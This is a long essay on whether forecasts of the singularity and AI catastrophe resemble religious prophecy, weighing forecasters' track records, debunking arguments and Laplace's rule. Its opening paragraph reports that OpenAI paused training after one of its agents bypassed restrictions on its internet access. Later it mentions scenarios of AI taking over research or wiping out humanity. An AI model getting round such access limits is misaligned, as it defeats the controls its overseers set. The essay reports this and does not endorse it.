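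In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on its internet access.

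People who want to slow AI development are not fatalists, since they evidently think that decisions made in the next few years could change the outcome. Amodei rejects the belief that doom is inevitable, and says that people who hold it may help to bring doom about. Ezra, by contrast, can't ask God to change the pace of an age whose length God has already set.

Critics can answer that religious movements call for action too. Mascareño argues in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse* (2024) that apocalyptic narratives present disaster as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now, and that this helps to justify political action and spending. In the book of Jonah, for example, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), Cannon asks his fellow Mormons to consider reading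 the darker prophecies about the millennium as warnings too, meant to make people work against what they describe.

A call to action doesn't show that a fear is secular, since some of the Christians who campaigned against slavery thought they were preparing for the millennium. It shows only that the people giving the warning are unlike premillennialists. A more useful difference is how the action is supposed to work. In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh saved themselves by changing God's mind, whereas an evaluator at an AI company looks for dangerous behaviour before a model's release, and others can check whether she found any, whatever their religious beliefs.

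A survey of 3,400 people in the United States and Canada suggests that what people will do about a catastrophe is linked to what they think will cause it. Nearly a third of the 1,409 American respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to Manchester Times' *1 in 3 think apocalypse will happen in their lifetime*. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked separately whether humans or supernatural forces would cause the end. Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us* reports that people who blamed human hubris were willing to take extreme measures to prevent it, but people who blamed supernatural forces were not.

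By this test, people who warn of AI catastrophe belong with the first group. But the survey covered the general public rather than AI researchers, and its respondents meant different things by the end of the world. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people mean extinction, while others mean a collapse or transformation of civilization that might even lead to a utopia. The finding also gives Andreessen grounds for concern, because people can take extreme measures against a danger that does not exist.

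Hughes gives the millennium bug as an example of a fear that led to useful action. In the late 1990s, writers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw the bug as a sign of the end times, and some people with no religious reason to worry bought generators, guns and food. Meanwhile, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on new equipment and repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed without major disruption.

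People still disagree about how much of that spending was necessary. The fault was real, and a programmer could find it in the code whatever the man with the generator believed. If governments and companies do slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, people will probably argue in the same way about whether the danger was real.

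## Do the forecasters behave like prophets?

Geraci thinks AI now meets a need that religion used to meet, and Stross thinks former Christians have reinvented their faith. Both are claims about motives, which nobody can observe directly, but they have consequences that anyone can check. If forecasters predict a machine because they want it to save them, we would expect them to predict that it will arrive before they die, to judge their own predictions leniently, and to find a reason to go on believing when a predicted date passes without it.

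### Saved just in time

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and live forever. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and in every case the predicted date matched the year the person would turn seventy.

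Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned this into a general law in 2007, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it affected forecasts of other technologies too. Kelly's "point" is the latest date on which a prediction can come true while its maker is still alive. According to his law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

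Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported. She found that predicted dates clustered just before the predictor's death, but the law requires only that they fall before it. A woman of thirty who expects to live to a hundred can satisfy the law with any date in the next seventy years, and most people who predict anything choose a nearer date. Even so, the law was a poor fit for the singularity predictions that Kelly collected. Only half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming that everyone would live to a hundred.

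The choice of lifespan can decide the result. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and predicts the singularity for 2045. That is 27 years too late to save him by Maes's measure, which assumes he lives to seventy, but three years before the end of his life by Kelly's.

Maes never wrote up her talk and did not keep her data, so nobody can check her result. Kelly also suggests that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can picture before they die. This explanation has nothing to do with salvation, and it would produce the same pattern among people who were not afraid of dying.

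Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger version. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had compiled. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when machines would match human intelligence. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, and they measured the gap between that date and the predicted arrival of AI.

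Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps had been spread evenly over eighty years, about one in eight would have fallen in that ten-year band. The 22 per cent may therefore be a little higher than chance would produce, but it is far from the perfect match that Maes reported. The paper presents this result under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured".

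This data doesn't support the weaker version either. Assuming that everyone lives to eighty, 31 of the 65 predictions that allow the comparison put AI's arrival within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* looked at age instead. If people expect AI just before they die, a seventy-year-old should expect it soon and a thirty-year-old should expect it in about half a century. In the same database, the correlation between a predictor's age and their predicted wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero.

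These results count against the law for human-level AI, but AI Impacts points out that such AI would not by itself save anyone from dying. Mind uploading or a singularity might. The wish to survive could therefore distort forecasts of uploading or a singularity without affecting forecasts of human-level AI. Maes was studying uploading, and nobody seems to have repeated her test on a sample that others can inspect.

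One of Kurzweil's forecasts bears directly on his own survival. He expects medicine to reach a stage at which it adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that anyone still alive by then could in principle live indefinitely. Dan Luu tracks the changing date of this forecast in *futurist predictions*, a long review of how well such forecasts have turned out. In 2001 Kurzweil expected to reach this stage within ten years, but in 2016 he expected to reach it by 2029, so the date had moved back eighteen years in the fifteen years between the two forecasts.

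In 2001 Kurzweil supported the forecast by saying that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year a year. Luu puts the real figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths, which can't continue indefinitely. It looks very much as if hope influenced the forecast. But this is only one man's forecast, and many people who aren't religious also want to go on living.

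### Always twenty years away

Another pattern in the database is better supported. Armstrong and Sotala found that people were especially likely to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes the predictors' work seem important but comes too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. If so, they are protecting their reputations, which is not a religious motive.

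The paper also mistakenly claimed that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The authors had apparently used a column describing how each person arrived at a prediction. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, so the comparison was partly of people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which does not affect their test of lifespans.

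Armstrong then divided the predictions by occupation. Among researchers who worked specifically on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 47 per cent among futurists. For everyone else the figure was 13 per cent, and half of their predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. He warned that the data were very sparse.

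The people who had devoted their careers to general AI were the most optimistic about it. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could career choice, because few people would spend their working lives on a machine they thought was at least a century away.

### Kurzweil's report card

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded his 147 predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and counted the first two groups towards a score of 86 per cent.

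Kurzweil had reason to complain about his critics, one of whom had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest. But he judged his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned small music players to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers.

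Even the number of predictions depends on who counts them. In an earlier self-assessment, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and called only one "just wrong".

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reports dividing Kurzweil's 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asking volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from true to false. His nine assessors judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. Someone else recruited a second group of volunteers through a website for altruists, and they graded the predictions more harshly. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

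Armstrong later organized a similar assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 34 assessors and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that Kurzweil did much worse, and that more than half of the grades were plain "false".

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
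| Armstrong's nine assessors, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| The second group, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors, as reported by Slashdot | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The independent figures are not exact either, because they depend on how the grades are counted. The 2019 percentages are shares of all the grades the assessors gave, not the share of predictions that came true. Luu objected to this and averaged the grades for each statement, which left only 3 of the 105 closest to "true" and 32 closest to "false". *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to him, repeated the calculation in several ways. It found 14 true statements when it counted a statement as true if "true" was its most common grade.

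Some of the statements were also much easier to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys but local roads would still be conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would not change. Other predictions came true or failed together because they all depended on the same trend in computer chips.

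Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent, based on a list of predictions on Wikipedia. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and Patrick Dixon, the best of the futurists Luu could grade, scored 10 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject and seldom studied their past mistakes.

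If he is right, Kurzweil's record is fairly ordinary for his profession. A religious motive isn't needed to explain it, especially since Kurzweil also had a commercial motive to say that his past forecasts were good. IEEE Spectrum describes executive courses that cost $15,000 for nine days and observes that such enterprises depend on the credibility of his vision.

Kurzweil's errors followed a pattern, however. The 2019 assessors unanimously judged several of his predictions about virtual reality false, including phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was really in the room, and a fully convincing virtual sense of touch. They rated him much more favorably for predicting that people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*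 suggested that he was generally better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and exaggerated how much hardware and biology would change.

Kurzweil has been least accurate about the virtual worlds and rebuilt bodies that reminded Geraci of Paul and 2 Baruch. Hope may have made him careless, but programs are also quicker to improve than bodies, because a programmer can test a change in an afternoon, while a doctor may need years.

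### Dorothy Martin's flood

For most of the past seventy years, the standard account of what believers do when a prophecy fails was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburbs who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

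The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences and waited with it. Martin sent everyone out to the back garden several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early on the 21st she received a new message saying that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned the newspapers and tried to win converts. The psychologists had predicted that people who had given up a great deal for a belief, and who had fellow believers around them, would defend it against the evidence and seek reassurance by persuading others. A year later Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. He and his colleagues thought the same process might explain how Christianity spread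 after the crucifixion.

Independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly unsealed archives, that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He finds that the group had been looking for converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent two press releases about the flood in August and September, and had lost his job at Michigan State University for trying to convert his student patients. After the flood didn't come, Martin recanted, the group broke up and its members soon stopped trying to convert anyone.

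The researchers also changed the group they were studying. Kelly reports that they fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Researchers made up a large share of the people in the room, so some of the devotion described in the book may have been their own acting.

Later studies had already given reasons for doubt. In 1962 Hardyck and Braden reported on a group of Pentecostals who did not start looking for converts after the apocalypse they predicted did not happen. In 1983 Balch and his colleagues found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, found that they made less effort to convert people after each failed prediction.

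Yet the Jehovah's Witnesses still exist, and scholars of new religions have often concluded that such groups usually survive. Kelly attributes this conclusion to survivorship bias, because a group that falls apart leaves nobody to study. He reexamined five groups that one influential review had counted as survivors. Two had disintegrated immediately, a third had lost many of its members, and he could not verify what had happened to a fourth.

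SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes The Debrief's report *Alarm Bells Went Off*. According to the report, Thomas Kelly has exposed many ethical breaches, but not everyone thinks he has overturned the older work. The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on the saucer case, because psychologists have since studied it in many laboratory experiments. He also allows that some of Martin's followers stayed among people who believed in flying saucers and a coming new age. They gave up her date but kept much of the outlook that had made it believable.

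A critic can therefore no longer cite Martin's group as proof that believers in the singularity will become more fervent if 2045 passes quietly. Most of them may lose interest instead. The critic's own examples also suffer from survivorship bias, because they omit people who predicted thinking machines for 1990 and then moved on to other subjects without writing books that could be compared with Revelation.

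### Changing the date

Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045, so he has not yet had to face a failed singularity. His handling of the smaller predictions is a little like Martin's last message, because he tends to find that they came true in some way other people had overlooked. But he published them with dates and reviewed them one by one when the time came, which made them easier for other people to check than most prophets' predictions.

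Other forecasters have publicly moved their dates, some earlier and some later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The group later pushed its estimates back and published further revisions in April and August 2026. On Metaculus, a website that scores its members on their forecasts, the typical date for general AI moved more than a decade closer during the early 2020s. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published new estimates from its own panel in June 2026.

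A person who revises a date may still hope to be saved, but a prophet such as Ezra could not have postponed the end because of new data. The revisions also suggest that these forecasters are responding to evidence, which they would have no reason to do if they had chosen their dates for comfort.

AI Impacts proposes a more direct test. If wishful thinking determines the dates, people who expect AI to be good for humanity should expect it sooner than people who fear it. The best-known forecasters do not fit this pattern. *AI 2027* warns that machines may wipe out humanity, yet it predicted that they would arrive much sooner than Kurzweil expects the singularity. Its forecast might have a different bias, since a warning gets more attention when the danger is near.

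People also exaggerate when eternal life isn't at stake. *2025 in ai predictions*, part of a yearly review, checked forecasts for 2025 made during that year or the previous two, and found that most had overestimated how fast AI would advance. The forecasts were about what software would be able to do within months.

### Unbelievers and a monthly ritual

Surveys can show what transhumanists believe about God, but not why they believe in uploading. James Hughes surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s. Most called themselves atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, and a minority said they were religious or spiritual. The survey of LessWrong users that Singler cites found even fewer believers.

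Like Noble's claim about unconscious myths, the motive claim is compatible with almost any result of this kind, because a critic can always say that the atheists needed a substitute for religion. Mormon transhumanists, who have had their own association since 2006, fit that explanation poorly because they already have a church that promises them resurrection.

Behavior may be better evidence than self-description, and some enthusiasts have behaved very much like missionaries. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. One suggested message promised a "technological utopia". The group said it aimed to bring about the singularity by 2045 at the latest, and claimed that greater awareness would make it come sooner.

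Doing something at a fixed hour does not make it religious, since millions of people turn off their lights at 8.30 one evening each March for Earth Hour, a campaign about climate change. But the Facebook group had an unusually weak idea of how its messages would work. Voters who care about the climate can elect a government that closes coal plants, while a stranger who receives a message about nanobots can do very little to make them arrive sooner, so the group's members were at least acting as if faith would help.

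Other transhumanists found the group embarrassing. In a LessWrong discussion of the group, one person said he was more troubled by people who treated the singularity as their retirement plan, and used it as an excuse to do nothing, than by people who treated it as the Rapture. Both kinds of people evidently exist, so some people do hold the belief devoutly. But nobody has counted them, so we can't conclude that devotion is usually what leads people to the belief.

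### What had arrived by late 2026

Good's forecast of machines that design machines has gained the most support. AI companies now report that their models do a growing share of the work of building the next ones. The companies choose how to measure this, and a high figure helps them attract investors. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean faster research. If a model writes nearly all the code but each experiment still takes a month, the next model may not arrive much earlier.

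In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining, so Yudkowsky's chain reaction had not started. Their finding does not rule out that it will start later.

Mind uploading has made no comparable progress. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The diagram is not a working copy of the fly's mind. Nobody has copied a person's mind into a computer or used a computer to bring back the dead.

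Faster computers may help scientists with all of this, and Kurzweil expects them to. But he is 78, and for now he depends on ordinary medicine to keep him alive until 2045.

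## Does resemblance to religion count against a forecast?

Even if the idea of the singularity descends from Christian hopes, resembles an apocalypse and appeals to people who fear death, as critics say, someone deciding whether to plan for the singularity still needs to know whether it will happen. John Gray, who presses the comparison as hard as anyone, conceded that Kurzweil's affinities with the mystics do not by themselves refute him. Other critics think the comparison should at least make people less confident in the forecast. They point to the belief's origins, the failure of earlier prophecies, or the way believers look and behave.

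### Where a belief comes from

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He implied that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies only because they had human bodies themselves. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, uses the remark to introduce what she calls genealogical anxiety, the worry that the origins of a belief will cast doubt on it. Most readers immediately feel that Xenophanes's explanation casts doubt on Greek theology, but it doesn't show that the theology is false, since gods with human bodies might exist anyway.

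The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false from its origin alone. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. In a book four years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted that how someone arrives at a theory is a separate question from whether the theory is any good. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have had the Nazis in mind. They condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

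"The singularity is a Christian idea, so it won't happen" commits the genetic fallacy. A debunking argument makes a weaker claim that is harder to answer. The claim is that a belief is unjustified because whatever caused it would have caused it whether or not it was true. Suppose a visitor reads 20 degrees on a wall thermometer, then notices that the needle is painted onto the dial. The room may well be at 20 degrees, but the visitor no longer has a reason to think so, because the needle would point to 20 at any temperature.

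Not every cause of a belief discredits it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), Roger White gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. To discredit the belief, a critic would have to find something wrong with the memory, for instance that White had dreamed it. Even that would not show that the baby is a girl, and a birth announcement would be as good evidence as before.

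Kurzweil hopes to re-create his dead father, and that hope might lead him to believe that computers will bring back the dead whether or not they can. Suppose a reader gave this a 10 per cent chance before she had heard of Kurzweil, and his confidence persuaded her to raise it to 20. If she learns that hope alone produced his confidence, she should go back to 10. She has no reason to go down to 5 unless hopeful people are usually wrong about such things, which the critic would have to show separately. Learning about his hope also doesn't affect the evidence from his graphs of computer prices, which anyone can check without knowing how he feels about his father.

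Srinivasan doubts that debunkers can establish even this much as a general rule, and she says that White and other philosophers share her doubts. She thinks the best version of the argument is that the believer used an unsafe method, one that could easily have produced a false belief. But the critic then has to say what the method was. She imagines being told that she is a feminist only because of left-wing indoctrination. She would answer that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, not to believe what she was taught. People would have to draw on their views about feminism, the subject of the dispute, to decide which description is right.

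Kurzweil can answer in the same way. His critics say he believes what he hopes is true, while he says he is extrapolating from trends in computing. Deciding which description is right requires checking whether the trends support his conclusions, and the debunking argument was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

Srinivasan adds that debunkers risk refuting themselves, because their own principles have accidental origins too. She notes that philosophers are much more likely to believe in the safety condition if they trained recently at Oxford. Critics of the singularity have a similar problem. Christian doubts about an earthly paradise go back to Augustine, so if Christian ancestry discredits the expectation of one, it discredits those doubts too.

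Forecasts are easier to assess than moral beliefs in one respect, because a forecaster's record can show which method he is using. Over fifteen years, Kurzweil pushed back his date for indefinite life extension by eighteen years. That is an equally good reason to distrust him on this subject whether or not his forecast resembles a religious one.

### Forecasting by psychoanalysis

The science journalist John Horgan has used the comparison with religion both well and badly. In his 2010 Scientific American piece *Singularity Schtick*, he complained that *The New York Times* had implied that the singularity deserved respect because successful people believed in it. He replied that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. The comparison is fair here because Horgan uses it to answer an appeal to the believers'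 intelligence, without claiming to refute the belief.

Horgan also called the singularity a cult, and said a conference where he had debated Kurzweil was a "revival meeting for the faithful". But he gave different reasons for rejecting it. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design fits into a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept discovering more complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome in the ten years since scientists announced the first draft. This argument can be tested against evidence, and some evidence has counted against it. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease.

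In a 2016 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Horgan suggested that the singularity was an escapist fantasy that distracted people from war and climate change. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to predict facts by psychoanalysing people, and that this never works. He then returned to what a machine would do once it could improve itself.

The origins of a belief can sometimes count against it. A patient who learns that her surgeon earns a bonus for every operation should give his advice less weight. But the bonus isn't evidence about the state of her appendix, so she still needs a scan. Horgan at least applies the same suspicion to himself. In another column for Scientific American, he wrote that what Srinivasan calls genealogical anxiety had bothered him since childhood.

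### Two hundred failed dates

In a 2018 article for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, Geraci remarks that no apocalyptic vision has come true and asks what reason anyone has to believe the latest promises. Thelot makes a similar argument about warnings of AI catastrophe, citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 announcements that the end was near. Thelot concludes that such warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as expressions of ancient anxieties.

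The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a record like this one. If *s* of *n* past attempts succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Without the added numbers, a short run of failures would imply that success is impossible. After 200 failures and no successes, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent.

The rule works only if the new forecast is the same sort of thing as the old ones, and the answer depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the new one. Most items on the list concern the Abrahamic religions, and a preacher who calculates a date from the Book of Daniel does not describe a process that an engineer could inspect. Geraci grants in his CenSAMM article that Moravec and Kurzweil point to measurable technical progress, which he finds more promising than someone's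 vision in the night.

Another possible class is dated predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala's database contained 15 that had failed by 2012 and none that had succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives 1/17, or about 6 per cent. This record also contains only failures, but it is shorter.

A third class is technical forecasts with a stated mechanism. There is no agreed list of these, but suppose a historian collected 40 cases in which someone named a physical process and said that it would transform the world, and ten came true. The rule would give 11/42, or about 26 per cent. The historian would have to include forecasts that have not come true, such as commercial fusion power and cities on the Moon, as well as those that have, such as aeroplanes and vaccines.

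| Reference class | Successes | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Announced dates for the end of the world | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Dated predictions of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 6% |
| Technical forecasts with a stated mechanism (invented figures) | 10 of 40 | 26% |

We can't use Laplace's rule or resemblance to choose between these classes. A forecast of superhuman machines resembles a prophecy in its scale and an engineering plan in its method. In his CenSAMM article, Geraci takes a possible distinction from the scholar Nick Montfort, who separates futurology from "future making", in which people build the future into working systems. Montfort's example is Douglas Engelbart, whose computer system used the newly invented mouse, suited the way people worked and foreshadowed the internet.

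The line is easier to draw in hindsight. Moravec went to work for a company that designed warehouse robots, which sounds like future making, but the company went bankrupt. Geraci also doubted in 2018 that Kurzweil's work at Google on suggested email replies could lead to godlike machines, but that doubt was technical, so technical progress can weaken it.

The 200 failures are also not independent, because many of these people calculated from the same few passages of scripture and so repeated one another's mistakes. If the list amounts to only 20 independent attempts, the estimate rises to 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. Each failure also showed only that the predicted date was wrong. Someone who wrongly expects to die on 200 different nights will still die eventually, so a series of failed dates doesn't show that the event will never happen.

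Even the lowest estimate does not support the conclusion about policy. A 0.5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 40 million lives, and people insure their houses against fire, which is less likely than that in any given year. A government could reasonably decide that the real chance was far below 0.5 per cent, but it would have to examine the machines first.

### Nobody left to keep the list

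A correct forecast of human extinction could never appear on Wikipedia's list, because nobody would be left to add it. Any list of extinction forecasts that someone reads will therefore contain only failures, however dangerous the world is. A reader would see the same record after a narrow escape as after centuries of safety, so she can't use it to determine which happened.

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, unintentionally provides an example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, American physicists asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and decided that it could not. Cegłowski tells his audience that they know the physicists were right because they are all attending the conference. Their presence does show that the atmosphere did not burn, but it cannot show whether the physicists were careful or lucky, since no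 audience could have gathered if the calculation had been wrong.

This defence doesn't cover the many prophecies of a judgement or a collapse that some people would live through, because survivors could have recorded those events. It doesn't cover hopeful forecasts either, since people would have known if the millennium had begun in 1844, as some Americans expected.

### A real danger that sounded like Revelation

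The physicists assessed the danger to the atmosphere by calculating whether a fire could sustain itself. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release 17.7 million electronvolts. The fire would spread if each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to set off another, and it would die out if the heat escaped too fast. The physicists found a satisfactory margin of safety. The resemblance between a burning sky and biblical prophecy had no bearing on their answer. Cegłowski says they could trust their calculation because physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks nobody understands minds nearly so well, which is a much better objection to confident forecasts about AI than their resemblance to Revelation.

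People have long used religious language about nuclear weapons. They talk about nuclear Armageddon, and since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock. Hal Lindsey read a nuclear war into the book of Revelation. But the two bombs the United States dropped on Japan killed more than 100,000 people, and several governments still have enough warheads to kill many millions.

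The origins of the nuclear forecast were no more respectable. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, nations destroy one another's cities with "atomic bombs", and the survivors found a peaceful world government. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. He later said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. A critic in 1933 could have accurately said that Szilard's fears came from a science-fiction story with an apocalyptic plot.

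MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) as a reply to the talk. Gray similarly argues that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security by judging Szilard's temperament.

One true forecast doesn't show that apocalyptic forecasts are often true. Wells was right about the weapon, almost exactly right about when the idea for it would come, and wrong about the world government. But the bomb shows that a real danger can look like a religious one, so a critic has to estimate how often real dangers do.

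### What the outside view can do

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years and that everyone must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour, the listener is completely convinced. On what Cegłowski calls the inside view, she should weigh their arguments, which she finds irrefutable. On the outside view, she should notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude from everything she knows about such people that they belong to a cult.

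He thinks that warnings about superintelligence fail on both views. On the inside view, for example, he argues that a brilliant machine might not be able to make people do what it wants, just as Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. The MIRI reply is that people, unlike cats, act on arguments and accept payment, and that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to fetch the cat.

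His outside arguments include one called "Religion 2.0". Atheists who can't believe in God, he says, can imagine building one, which will be all-powerful, all-knowing and either kind or a devil. As in a religion, the matter is urgent and the believers need money. He counts four ways in which this machine might make people immortal:

- It could keep their bodies young with medical nanotechnology.
- It could scan their brains, even frozen ones, and run the copies on a computer.
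- It could reconstruct the dead from other people's memories and surviving records.
- If the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might have kept backups.

He says no other belief system offers so many scientific routes to eternal life. But these are separate proposals, and we can learn little from their number about whether any of them would work. The description of the machine is also rather broad, because almost anything with enough power will match if the machine can be either God or the Devil.

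Cegłowski is more persuasive when he describes his own weaknesses. He used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio programme about conspiracies, and sometimes stopped under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who read several crank histories and believed each in turn, although they contradicted each other.

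Someone who can be persuaded of false claims almost as easily as true ones learns very little from being persuaded. Suppose she gives a strange claim a 1 per cent chance, and a clever advocate could convince her of 90 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones. If the advocate convinces her, she should raise her estimate only to about 1.1 per cent. If she can't judge arguments any better than that, she is right to pay attention to outward signs of religion, such as robes.

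The MIRI reply accepts that looking like a crank is evidence, but argues that it counts for little once a listener has examined the argument. People can mock a clown just as easily whether he says that two and two make four or five, so the mockery doesn't show which answer is right. History and psychology would have given people reason to bet against the Wright brothers, but physics would not. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and the results.

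This is good advice for people who can examine the argument, but Cegłowski complains that many people can't. The reply also gives the example of Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat. If he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, everyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him. They would have been wrong, though the same reasoning would have been right about nearly everyone else who made such a prediction. The reply's better point is that it matters how much harm a mistake would do. When people can test a claim easily, they can safely dismiss every unlikely success until it happens, unless the first success would be a disaster.

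Several of Cegłowski's outside arguments concern the harm the belief does, not whether it is true. He says it encourages grandiosity, makes rich men think they are Batman and gives companies an excuse to collect more data. He may be right about all this, but a true belief could do the same harm.

He called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quoted the line without its last four words when it presented his talk to new readers nearly ten years later. Those words matter because the technology has changed, and evaluators now test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The comparison with religion has not dated in the same way, but only because no laboratory result could affect it.

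### Sixty per cent and eighty per cent

A critic can still argue that resembling religion makes a forecast less likely to come true, even if it doesn't refute the forecast. This is correct if false forecasts resemble religion more often than true ones do.

Suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000 forecasts that promise to change everything are true, and that 60 per cent of the true ones and 80 per cent of the false ones look religious. Then 60 true forecasts and 720 false ones look religious. If all we know about a forecast is that it belongs to this group, its chance of being true is 60 in 780, or about 7.7 per cent. The resemblance has lowered the estimate only slightly, from 10 per cent.

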